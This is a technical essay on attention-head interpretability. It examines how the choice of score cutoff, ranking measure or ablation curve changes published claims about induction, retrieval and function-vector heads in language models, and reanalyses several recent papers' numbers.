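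A reader who counts the cells that stand out in a heatmap is applying a cutoff by eye, as Ren and colleagues did with theirs. The colour scale affects where that cutoff falls. If every score above 0.5 gets the same shade, a head at 0.55 looks the same as a head at 0.95. Publishing the scores as a file avoids this, and a model with 1,024 heads needs only 1,024 numbers per score.

Heatmaps also make it hard to judge whether the scores form separate groups. A plot of the score distribution, like those from Olsson and colleagues, shows any gap between the high scores and the rest, but not which heads scored high.

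Researchers can compare two sets of scores head by head. Bajaj and colleagues subtract each base model's induction scores from those of its instruction-tuned version. Scores rise in Gemma, especially in later layers. They fall in Mistral and Llama and hardly change in Qwen. A count of heads above a cutoff could miss such changes. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a head that goes from 0.31 to 0.45 is not counted in either model.

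They also report the mean m and standard deviation s of each model's scores. These limit how many heads can score highly, since the share of heads above a value t (where t is greater than m) is at most

s² / (s² + (t − m)²)

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so at most 6.5% of the 1,024 heads (66 heads) can score above 0.5. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, with a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the limit is 98%, which is almost uninformative.

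*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool from Anthropic that draws each head as a point on a scatter plot. The user chooses what the axes and colours show, such as the layer or the induction score, and can look at examples of where a head attends. The induction score measures attention to literal induction targets in ordinary text instead of random sequences.

As they note, this score misses inexact induction because it counts only exact repeats of a token. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, matches rhymes. If an earlier line of verse ended in "dream", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and makes a line break more likely next. Other heads match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". Luger and colleagues find more inexact matching in the middle layers than in the early ones, so a plot of induction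 scores by layer probably understates induction in the middle layers.

A single score also can't describe a head with several unrelated behaviours. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "776" to "1" in the year "1776", from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from each line break to an earlier one.

Some findings about a single head don't need a scale. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is in another country. In 98% of the sentences, a certain head attends from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time. This result doesn't require a cutoff for how much attention counts as a lot, because it compares cities in the same sentence. But it doesn't show how much more attention the foreign city gets.

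### Sums and maxima

Suppose model A has two heads with an induction score of 0.9, model B has six with a score of 0.35, and all other heads in both models score zero.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads above 0.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Heads above 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of scores | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Sum of squared scores | 1.62 | 0.74 |
| Highest score | 0.9 | 0.35 |

Model B has three times as many induction heads as A with a cutoff of 0.3 and none with a cutoff of 0.4. The sum of scores avoids this jump. For scores between 0 and 1, it equals the area under the count curve,

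Σ s(h) = ∫ N(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

so it gives every possible cutoff the same weight.

The sum treats one head at 0.9 the same as nine heads at 0.1. Squaring the scores first gives strong heads more weight and puts model A ahead. More generally, one can raise each score to a power p before adding. When p is close to zero, the sum is roughly the number of heads that score above zero, and when p is very large, only the highest scores matter. Model A overtakes model B when p is about 1.16, so the choice of p can decide the comparison, as the choice of cutoff did.

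Many low scores can also make up a large part of the sum. A thousand heads with uniform attention, each scoring about 0.014 on 50 random tokens written twice, would contribute 14, several times as much as the heads of interest in either model. Larger models would then have higher sums just because they have more heads. Subtracting the uniform score from every head's score removes most of this effect.

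Weak heads don't affect the highest score. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* tracks the best head's prefix-matching score through training, fits a series of straight lines to the curve, and dates the emergence of induction heads to the first bend. Suppose the best score stays at 0.02 until the model has seen 40 million tokens, then rises steadily to 0.80 at 100 million. The first bend is at 40 million. A cutoff of 0.2 would date the emergence to about 54 million tokens, and a cutoff of 0.6 would date it to about 85 million.

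Using this method, the paper finds that induction heads emerge after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training updates, where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986. A cutoff might have given different exponents. The paper finds that the best score rises more slowly when sequences are shorter, so a date based on a cutoff would mix up when the rise starts with how fast it is.

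The highest score doesn't show how many heads reached it, and different heads may have the highest score at different stages of training. It also tends to be higher in models with more heads, because they have more chances to produce a high score. The paper's conclusion that no induction heads form when sequences have 16 tokens or fewer still depends on a criterion for when attention is no better than random.

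### Comparing rankings

Spearman correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of all the heads. Each head gets a rank on both scores. If d is the difference between a head's two ranks and n is the number of heads, then without ties

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

This is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, a single-author workshop abstract, uses it to test whether one can predict induction scores without running the model. In models with RoPE, a matrix G determines how strongly a head matches two tokens by content, and RoPE changes this matrix by an amount P(Δ) when the tokens are Δ positions apart. Bento calculates

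ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model accepts. A low ρ means that distance has little effect on how the head can match tokens. Induction heads look for matching content wherever it occurs, so Bento expects them to have a low ρ.

| Model | Spearman correlation of ρ with the induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads rank on ρ |
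|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The correlations are strong, but they mostly reflect the majority of heads, which are clearly not induction heads. Mistral-7B has a stronger correlation than SmolLM2-1.7B, yet its top ten induction heads are harder to find using ρ. Finding all ten would mean searching the 30% of its 1,024 heads with the lowest ρ, or about 307 heads.

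Ties are a bigger problem for retrieval scores, because many heads score exactly zero. Tied heads share the average of their ranks, so their order carries no information. If a share p of the heads is tied on one score and there are no ties on the other, the correlation can't be higher than about

√(1 − p³)

Bayram found that 86% of heads in Qwen2.5-7B have a retrieval score of zero, which puts this limit at 0.60. A second score would correlate no higher even if it ranked the other 14% in exactly the same order and put them all above the rest.

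Ties can also make agreement look better than it is. If two scores were zero for the same 86% of heads and random for the other 14%, their rank correlation would be about 0.99. Reporting the share of zeros is therefore useful, as is a second correlation for only the heads that score above zero on at least one of the two scores. Bento's induction scores are averages of attention weights, which are almost never exactly zero, but noise could still affect the order of the many heads that score close to zero.

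To compare only the highest-scoring heads, researchers can count how many heads two top-k lists share. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, finds that small models solving arithmetic problems usually give the last number in their written working as the answer. Liu tests whether induction heads do this copying by comparing the 20 heads with the highest induction scores to the 20 most involved in copying the answer. Liu's induction score is the prefix-matching score multiplied by a copying score, so neither needs its own cutoff. However, a head with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets the same product, 0.18, as one with 0.6 and 0.3.

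Two random lists of k heads from a model with n heads share k²/n heads on average:

| Model | Heads in total | Shared by the two top 20s | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 7 | 1.9 | 0.0009 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.34 |

Gemma's lists share more heads than Llama's, but Llama's overlap is further above chance because Llama has more heads. Liu describes a gradient from Gemma to Qwen, but the comparison may mix two measures. Liu seems to rank Qwen's heads by how much they restore the answer in a patching experiment, which Liu ran only on Qwen. The Spearman correlation between that ranking and the induction scores is 0.046. Ranking Qwen's heads by their attention to the answer instead raises it to 0.254, close to Llama's 0.248.

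The overlap still depends on k, and k = 20 covers nearly a tenth of Gemma's heads but only 4% of Llama's. Plotting the number of shared heads for every k, next to the number expected by chance, would remove the need to choose k.

### Scoring a ranking against known heads

If researchers already have a list of heads that do a task, they can check how near the top of a ranking those heads come. Precision at k is the share of the top k heads that are on the list, and recall at k is the share of the list that is in the top k. Average precision combines them. For a list of R heads, the usual definition is

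AP = (1/R) Σ precision at k, summed over the ranks k at which a listed head appears

If the list has two heads and they rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so the average precision is 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Beyond Patching* to test a new way of finding the heads that matter for a task. For several paraphrases of each prompt, they calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to improve its answers. They then rank heads by how much they contribute to the changes that the prompts have in common. For GPT-2 small, they compare the ranking with the 26 heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* found to be involved in choosing the right name.

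The top ten heads are all among the 26 for both the new method and EAP-IG, an established method that needs pairs of contrasting prompts. But average precision is 0.694 for the new method and between 0.86 and 0.89 for EAP-IG and its close relatives, while a random ranking would score about 0.21. Since both top tens are perfect, the difference comes from the other 16 listed heads, where precision must average about 0.50 for the new method and about 0.8 for EAP-IG. Zhang and colleagues place the gap between ranks 15 and 50, where EAP-IG finds induction and duplicate-token heads that their method misses.

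Average precision needs no cutoff for the ranking, but the list of 26 heads used to score it required a cutoff for how much a head must contribute. In another analysis, Zhang and colleagues identify seven heads as specific to the name task, and six of them are on the list. The seventh, L8H3, counts as an error even if it does contribute.

Adding a borderline head to the list can raise or lower average precision. A list of the heads ranked first, second and fourth has an average precision of 0.92. Adding the third-ranked head raises it to 1, while adding the twentieth-ranked head lowers it to 0.74. Average precision also weights every listed head equally, however much each contributes.

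### Ablation curves

An ablation curve can be reported without a list of which heads match the pattern. It plots the model's performance against k, the number of top-ranked heads removed. Its purpose here is to compare rankings, not to choose a cutoff.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) compare scores for retrieval heads this way in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They study questions that a model can't answer by matching words. In their example, a head has to attend to "Eiffel Tower" to produce the answer "Yuki". The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues doesn't count this because the model doesn't output the token that the head attends to. Their own score, LOCOS, measures how much the head's output from the relevant passage raises the logit of the right answer, minus its average effect from an equally long stretch of other text.

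Performance is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the model's answer overlaps with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scores 0.401 when intact:

| How the heads were ranked | Top 5 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Older retrieval score, from literal copying tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Older retrieval score, from the new questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

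Removing random heads leaves the score between 0.358 and 0.402 at every k. LOCOS therefore finds heads that matter more for these questions, whatever cutoff defines a retrieval head. Removing the LOCOS heads hardly affects the model's arithmetic or its recall of facts from training, so the removal doesn't simply break the model.

When curves cross, the better score depends on k or on the model. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the heads selected by a version of LOCOS that uses only attention weights does more damage at larger k than removing those selected by LOCOS itself. With 20 heads removed, performance falls to 0.118 with the attention-only version and 0.369 with LOCOS. In the other five models, removing the heads selected by LOCOS does about as much damage or more.

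The curve also measures what the top k heads do as a group. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the LOCOS heads as a circuit that is important collectively, not as a list of individually important heads.

As in Bayram's experiments, testing a single value of k can be misleading. Liu removed heads from Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting with those that attend most to the right answer, and tested whether the model could still copy that answer from its working:

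| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 93.5% |
| 14 | 85.5% |
| 15 | 67.5% |
| 17 | 56.5% |
| 18 | 46.0% |
| 20 | 22.0% |

A summary of a curve can depend on where the experiment ends. Liu summarises the curve by the number of heads whose removal does half the damage, and gives this as 17. "Half the damage" seems to mean half of the accuracy drop with 20 heads removed, since accuracy with 17 removed is still more than half its starting value. If Liu had stopped at 18 heads, the same rule would have given 15.

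Performance doesn't always fall steadily as more heads are removed. Bajaj and colleagues measured the probability that the instruction-tuned Gemma gave to the word that followed the repeated word in a list. It was 0.0035 with one induction head removed, 0.0007 with 40 removed, and 0.0016 with 80 removed. An experiment that removed only 40 heads would have suggested a larger effect than one that removed 80.

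Rescaling a curve can also cause problems. Zhang and colleagues replace each head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt, then scale performance so that it is 1 with no heads replaced and 0 with all of them replaced. For comparisons of numbers in Pythia 160M, replacing all the heads makes so little difference that the scaled values become unstable, rising above 1.5 or falling below −0.5. Random rankings give similarly unstable values. Reporting the unscaled performance as well would let readers see when this happens.

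### When a label is still necessary

Researchers still need a yes-or-no label when they have to treat some heads differently from others. Bento, for example, applies YaRN, a way of adapting RoPE to longer texts, to only the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ. Each head either gets the adjustment or doesn't. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was as follows:

| Heads adjusted | Texts of 512 tokens | Texts of 4,096 tokens |
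|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| Half, chosen by ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |

The cutoff is a setting of the method here, so researchers can choose it by trying several values and comparing the results. Bento reports only one value. Both adjustments make predictions worse because the texts are short enough for the unmodified model. Adjusting fewer heads might therefore do less damage, regardless of which heads are chosen. A comparison with a random half of the heads would show whether selecting them by ρ helps.

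Labels are also useful for naming the parts of a circuit or choosing which heads to examine by hand. Zhang and colleagues sort the components of GPT-2 small by whether they serve most tasks, a family of related tasks, or one task. They run the classification in four versions, which differ in how they group the tasks and combine the scores, and count only the components that get the same label every time.

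A researcher can choose a range of plausible cutoffs, label a head as matching the pattern only if it passes all of them, and list the heads that pass only some, with their scores. Going by the scores from Yamagiwa and colleagues, five heads in GPT-2 small would count as induction heads at every cutoff from 0.35 to 0.5, and at least five more would count at only some.

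## Which published claims depend on the cutoff?

Most published claims about attention heads concern how common a type is, whether larger models have more heads of that type, when it appears in training, or how two models or two types compare. Researchers rarely repeat these analyses at other cutoffs, but they often publish enough numbers to work out what the results would be.

### The share of heads doing specialised work

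*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that 17–19% of a model's heads do identifiable specialised work, and that this share stays the same as models grow. Xu ranks heads by how varied their outputs are during training, takes the top of the ranking, and counts the heads whose strongest pattern is at least 30×. That gives 28 of the top 30 in GPT-2 124M, 27 of the top 30 in Pythia 160M and 65 of the top 80 in Pythia 410M. Xu then divides each count by the total number of heads in that model, which gives 19.4%, 18.8% and 16.9%.

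The numerator leaves out every head below the top 30 or 80. Since 30 of 144 is 20.8%, and so is 80 of 384, the share couldn't have exceeded 20.8% in any of the three models. Other stopping points give other shares:

| Heads examined | GPT-2 124M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 10.4% | 3.6% |
| Top 30 | 19.4% | 7.0% |
| Top 50 | – | 11.7% |
| Top 80 | – | 16.9% |
| All | at least 40% | more than 80% |

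The last row combines figures from different parts of the preprint. In GPT-2 124M, 29 heads have first-token attention as their strongest pattern at the same 30× cutoff. None of them is in the top 30, so at least 57 of the 144 heads match a pattern. In Pythia 410M, Xu puts the share of first-token heads at 70% or more, and about 45 other heads in the top 80 match other patterns. With every head included, the share of matching heads is above 17–19% in both models and differs between them.

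Xu counts heads that attend to the first token as specialised, though one could object to that. They make up 20 of the 65 specialised heads in Pythia 410M. Without them, the share of specialised heads is 19% in GPT-2 124M, about 15% in Pythia 160M and about 12% in Pythia 410M, so the share would fall as models grow.

Lowering the selectivity cutoff doesn't help either. The two heads in GPT-2 124M's top 30 that match no pattern have selectivities of 11× to 13×, so a cutoff of 10× would raise the share only to the 20.8% ceiling. The claimed eightfold range of model sizes is also overstated. The three models run from 124 to 410 million parameters, a factor of 3.3, and Xu gives no share for the smaller TS-51M.

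The figures measure the percentage of top-ranked heads that match a pattern, which is between 81% and 93%. This needs to be compared with the percentage among the other heads. If more than 80% of all heads in Pythia 410M match a pattern, then finding 81% among the top 80 means the ranking picks them out no better than a random draw.

Xu responds to the worry that the share is an artefact by citing a separate count, of heads above the noise floor, which gives about 18% in Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. But that count uses only induction selectivity and a floor below 2×, while the original uses six patterns and a cutoff of 30×. In Pythia 410M, the noise-floor count includes 71 heads, whereas only one of the top 80 is labelled induction. Counts this different can agree on a percentage by coincidence. The noise-floor share varies widely in the larger models, so Xu limits the claim to models of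 similar family and scale.

The share also changes as a single model trains. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from June, repeats the noise-floor count at five points in the training of Pythia 1B and finds 20 to 43 of the 128 heads above the floor, or 16% to 34%.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends examining the top 18% of heads in a new model because of the 17–19% figure. Anyone who follows that advice and calculates specialised heads as a share of all heads will get at most 18%, because they haven't examined the rest.

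### Whether induction circuits stay small

The same preprint concludes that induction circuits have 3 to 11 heads in models from GPT-2 124M to OLMoE, and that they grow more slowly than the total number of heads. The table behind this conclusion uses a cutoff of 50× for most models but lists GPT-2 124M as "3–6 (depending on threshold)". The 3 seems to come from an early test in which Xu ablated six heads, three of them induction heads, rather than from a count at any cutoff. The table also omits Pythia 160M, where ablating two induction heads cut accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%.

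Here are the counts with 50× throughout, next to what one would expect if every model had the same share of induction heads as Pythia 410M (2.9%):

| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads at 50× | Expected at 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-2 124M | 144 | 5 or 6 | 4 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 7 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 11 |

If circuits made up a constant share of each model's heads, they would contain 4 to 11 heads, nearly the range that Xu reports. The total number of heads varies only threefold across these models, so we can't conclude from this range that circuits grow more slowly than the total. The evidence for slower growth comes from OLMo and OLMoE, which have fewer induction heads than expected, but they also differ from the Pythia models in design and training data.

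The two Pythia models make a cleaner comparison. Suppose the number of induction heads N grows with the total number of heads H as

N ∝ H^b

so that b = 1 means a constant share and b below 1 means slower growth. At 50×, Pythia 1B has 3 induction heads and Pythia 410M has 11, so

b = log(11/3) / log(384/128) ≈ 1.18

which is slightly faster than the total. With the noise floor as the cutoff, the counts are 33 and 71, and b is about 0.70. Two models can't establish a law of growth, but they are enough to show that the direction of the claim depends on the cutoff.

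The claim that circuits are small depends less on the cutoff. At any cutoff of 50× or higher, induction heads make up less than 5% of the heads in each of the five models, though Xu's noise-floor counts are several times higher.

### When induction heads appear

A cutoff on a score also fixes the date on which a head or circuit seems to form. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu screens Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at up to ten checkpoints each and dates induction to the first checkpoint where at least three heads pass 50×. That rule has two cutoffs, one for the selectivity and one for the number of heads. The dates for OLMo 1B, in tokens of training text, show what the number of heads does:

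| Heads required above 50× | Date |
|---|---|
| One | 2 billion, or earlier |
| Two | 10 billion |
| Three | 23 billion |
| Five | Never |

The 2 billion figure is only an upper limit because OLMo's developers published no earlier checkpoint. The five-head milestone has no date for OLMo because none of its sampled checkpoints has five such heads, although Pythia 1B and OLMoE both reach it.

The date of 23 billion tokens is doubtful. According to another table in the preprint, the last of OLMo's three final induction heads, L12H8, passes 50× only at the final checkpoint, after 3,048 billion tokens. A third head could have passed 50× by 23 billion tokens only if it later fell back, but Xu describes OLMo as a model where heads join the circuit and none drop out. If no head fell back, the three-head rule would put the start of induction at the end of training. L12H8 finishes at 56×, so with a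 cutoff of 60× the finished model would have only two induction heads. The two-head date is probably the most useful, since ablating OLMo's two strongest heads removed nearly all of its induction.

How much a stricter cutoff delays the date depends on how fast the score is rising. If s(n) is a head's score after n tokens, then raising the cutoff by a small amount d delays the date by about

d / s′(n)

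where s′(n) is the increase in the score per token at that point. The delay is short while the score climbs steeply, and long once it has levelled off. L4H4, the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, does both:

| Tokens | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4× |
| 6.3 billion | 172× |
| 21 billion | 151× |
| 80 billion | 148× |
| 300 billion | 182× |

With any cutoff from 4× to 171×, the head first qualifies at 6.3 billion tokens. With a cutoff of 175×, it doesn't qualify until the end of training, at 300 billion tokens, and with a cutoff of 200× it never does.

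The date is stable up to 171× partly because this series has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. If selectivity followed a straight line between those two points on logarithmic axes, it would pass 10× at about 1.7 billion tokens, 50× at 3.5 billion and 100× at 4.9 billion. The real increase may have been more sudden. In a separate measurement at 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found that the most selective induction head in Pythia 1B was already at 125×. So at least one head had passed 50× within a third of the tokens that the main series suggests, and the spacing of the checkpoints affected the date more than the cutoff did here.

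The preprint's main claim compares two dates. In OLMo and OLMoE, it says, induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier in tokens than attention sinks do. Induction dates from the three-head rule, and sinks date from when half of all heads have first-token attention as their strongest pattern. Other shares give other ratios:

| Share of first-token heads required | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
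|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1× | 11× | 2× |
| 30% | 13× | 11× | 5× |
| 50% | 48× | 11× | 21× |
| 70% | Never | 11× | 84× |

OLMo's ratio doesn't change because its share of first-token heads jumps from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints. In OLMoE, where the share rises gradually, the ratio can be anywhere from 2 to 84. The order holds at every level in the table for OLMoE, and in OLMo if two induction heads are enough, but the factor of 10 to 20 doesn't hold. An even looser rule, requiring only one head of each type, gives no order in OLMoE because both types are already present at its first published checkpoint.

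Xu's finding that induction circuits change their membership during training depends much less on the cutoff. The heads that pass when the circuit first appears have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.3 with those that pass at the end, and the overlap stays between 0.2 and 0.5 for cutoffs from 30× to 100×. The exact overlap is unreliable with so few heads, but some individual heads change far too much for the cutoff to matter. In OLMoE, L7H15 drops from 165× to 3× and L6H1 from 156× to 1×. But in Pythia 1B, L5H7 declines from 164× to around 50×, so whether it left the circuit does depend on the cutoff.

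A head can lose the induction label and still help the model do induction. Ablating L6H1 in the finished OLMoE still lowers induction accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline below 5%. L6H1 has become a duplicate-token head, and Xu argues that finding the earlier copy of a token is part of how the model does induction. Ablating heads that had turned into attention sinks caused no clear drop in accuracy.

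### Copy-paste models and ordinary models

An ordinary language model chooses its next token from its whole vocabulary. In the October 2026 preprint *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi add a second mechanism that picks an earlier position in the text and repeats the token there. The model learns when to use each. They ask whether the rest of the network then needs fewer induction heads, which do a similar job.

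The test uses a sequence of random tokens written twice, and a head counts as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. Each model has 1.7 billion parameters and 768 heads. With 128 tokens in total, the copy-paste models have 4 induction heads (about 0.5%) and the ordinary ones have 13 to 15 (about 1.7–2.0%).

At this cutoff, the ordinary models have at least nine more matching heads than the copy-paste models. That gap is fairly large compared with the one or two heads separating Pythia 1B and OLMoE, which swap places between 50× and 30×. To close the gap between the ordinary and copy-paste models, a higher cutoff would have to remove at least nine more heads from the ordinary models, or a lower cutoff would have to add at least nine more to the copy-paste models. Either is possible, since many heads can have similar scores, but a small change in the cutoff is unlikely to reverse the order.

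The size of the difference is less certain. Godey and Artzi say that copy-paste models usually concentrate induction in "a single sharp head". If the other three of the four heads counted score well below that one, a cutoff between them would reduce the count to one. The ratio would then depend on how many of the 13 to 15 heads in the ordinary models also pass the higher cutoff. Godey and Artzi show the individual scores in a heatmap and plot the counts for longer sequences, but state exact counts only for 128 tokens and a cutoff of 0.3.

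Longer sequences change both the test and how strict a given cutoff is. Uniform attention would score about 0.011 with 128 tokens and 0.0007 with 2,048, so a cutoff of 0.3 is about 28 times the uniform score on the short sequence and more than 400 times on the long one.

Godey and Artzi test three model designs, one of which uses sliding-window attention, where a head can attend only to the latest 256 tokens. In a sequence of T tokens, the induction target is T/2 − 1 positions back, so it is outside the window once T exceeds 512. Every head in a sliding-window model must then score zero, so the difference between copy-paste and ordinary models of this design disappears, whatever the cutoff.

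In the design with full attention, heads can attend to the target at any length, but the ordinary model stops copying well. With 2,048 tokens, it predicts the second copy worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would. A low count of induction heads at that length would suggest that the model fails at the task. In a copy-paste model, which predicts the second copy almost perfectly, a low count could instead mean that the new mechanism does the copying, so the count alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

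The ordinary models also have more induction heads than the 3 to 11 that Xu found. With 128 tokens, a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the target gives it 27 to 54 times the average for the other positions, depending on the position in the second copy. This is close to Xu's cutoff of 50 times but mostly a little looser, so some of the 13 to 15 heads might not pass Xu's test.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

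Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as a list of words paired with their opposites. Induction heads were the leading explanation for this ability until researchers identified function-vector heads, whose outputs seem to carry a compact description of the task. Adding that description to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

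Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they averaged its output over correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which makes the examples uninformative, and replaced the head's output with the stored average. The function-vector score is how much this raises the model's output for the right answer:

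F = f(shuffled prompt, with the head's average output) − f(shuffled prompt)

They averaged the score over 37 tasks and, following earlier work, took the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function-vector heads. This rule finds function-vector heads in every model, even Llama-2-7B, whose function-vector scores they describe as very low. It also fixes the number of induction heads at 2% of a model's heads, so nobody could use it to test Xu's claim about growth.

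With these lists, seven of the 12 models have no head on both, and the other five have an overlap of 5–15%, measured as a share of one list. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two types are mostly distinct. But the lists are so short that zero is often the likeliest result:

| Models | Heads in total | Heads in the top 2% | Smallest overlap above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1 | 100% |
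| Pythia 160M, Pythia 1B, GPT-2 small | 128 or 144 | 3 | 33% |
| Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B, GPT-2 medium | 384 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 14 | 7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B, Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 20 | 5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 24 | 4% |

Since no model has an overlap above 15%, the four models with the fewest heads must all be among the seven with zero overlap. Two random lists of three heads from a model with 144 heads would share none about 94% of the time. Even in a model with 1,024 heads, two random lists of 20 would share none about two thirds of the time. Zero overlap is therefore weak evidence that different heads perform the two functions.

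In most of the models, function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores. The typical function-vector head would therefore count as an induction head under a top-10% cutoff, but almost none do under the top-2% cutoff. Yin and Steinhardt report both the small overlap and the high percentiles, and they describe the two types as distinct but correlated. This is more accurate than calling them only distinct, and the correlation doesn't depend on the cutoff for induction heads.

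"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" mainly claims that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from examples. It tested this by ablating between 1% and 20% of heads. Ablating function-vector heads did more damage, especially in larger models, but the difference shrank as more heads were removed. The lists of function-vector and induction heads also overlap more as they get longer, so part of this convergence could come from removing the same heads in both experiments.

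To control for this, they repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of heads on the other score. Removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage. Within the range they tested, the claim doesn't depend on how many heads they removed.

However, the share of induction heads spared stayed at 2% throughout. In a model with 1,024 heads, ablating 20% means removing about 205 function-vector heads while sparing only 20 induction heads. The removed heads can include some that rank just below the top 2% for induction. Sparing the top 10% would be a stricter control, but it would leave less to test, because the strongest function-vector heads tend to have high induction scores and many of them would be spared too. Sweeping the exclusion cutoff from 1% to 10% would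 show how much the effect of function-vector heads depends on heads that also do some induction.

The choice of performance measure matters more than any of these percentages. Olsson and colleagues measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrinks as models grow. The order is reversed on their other measure, but they used the same 2% exclusion for both, so the cutoff can't explain the reversal.
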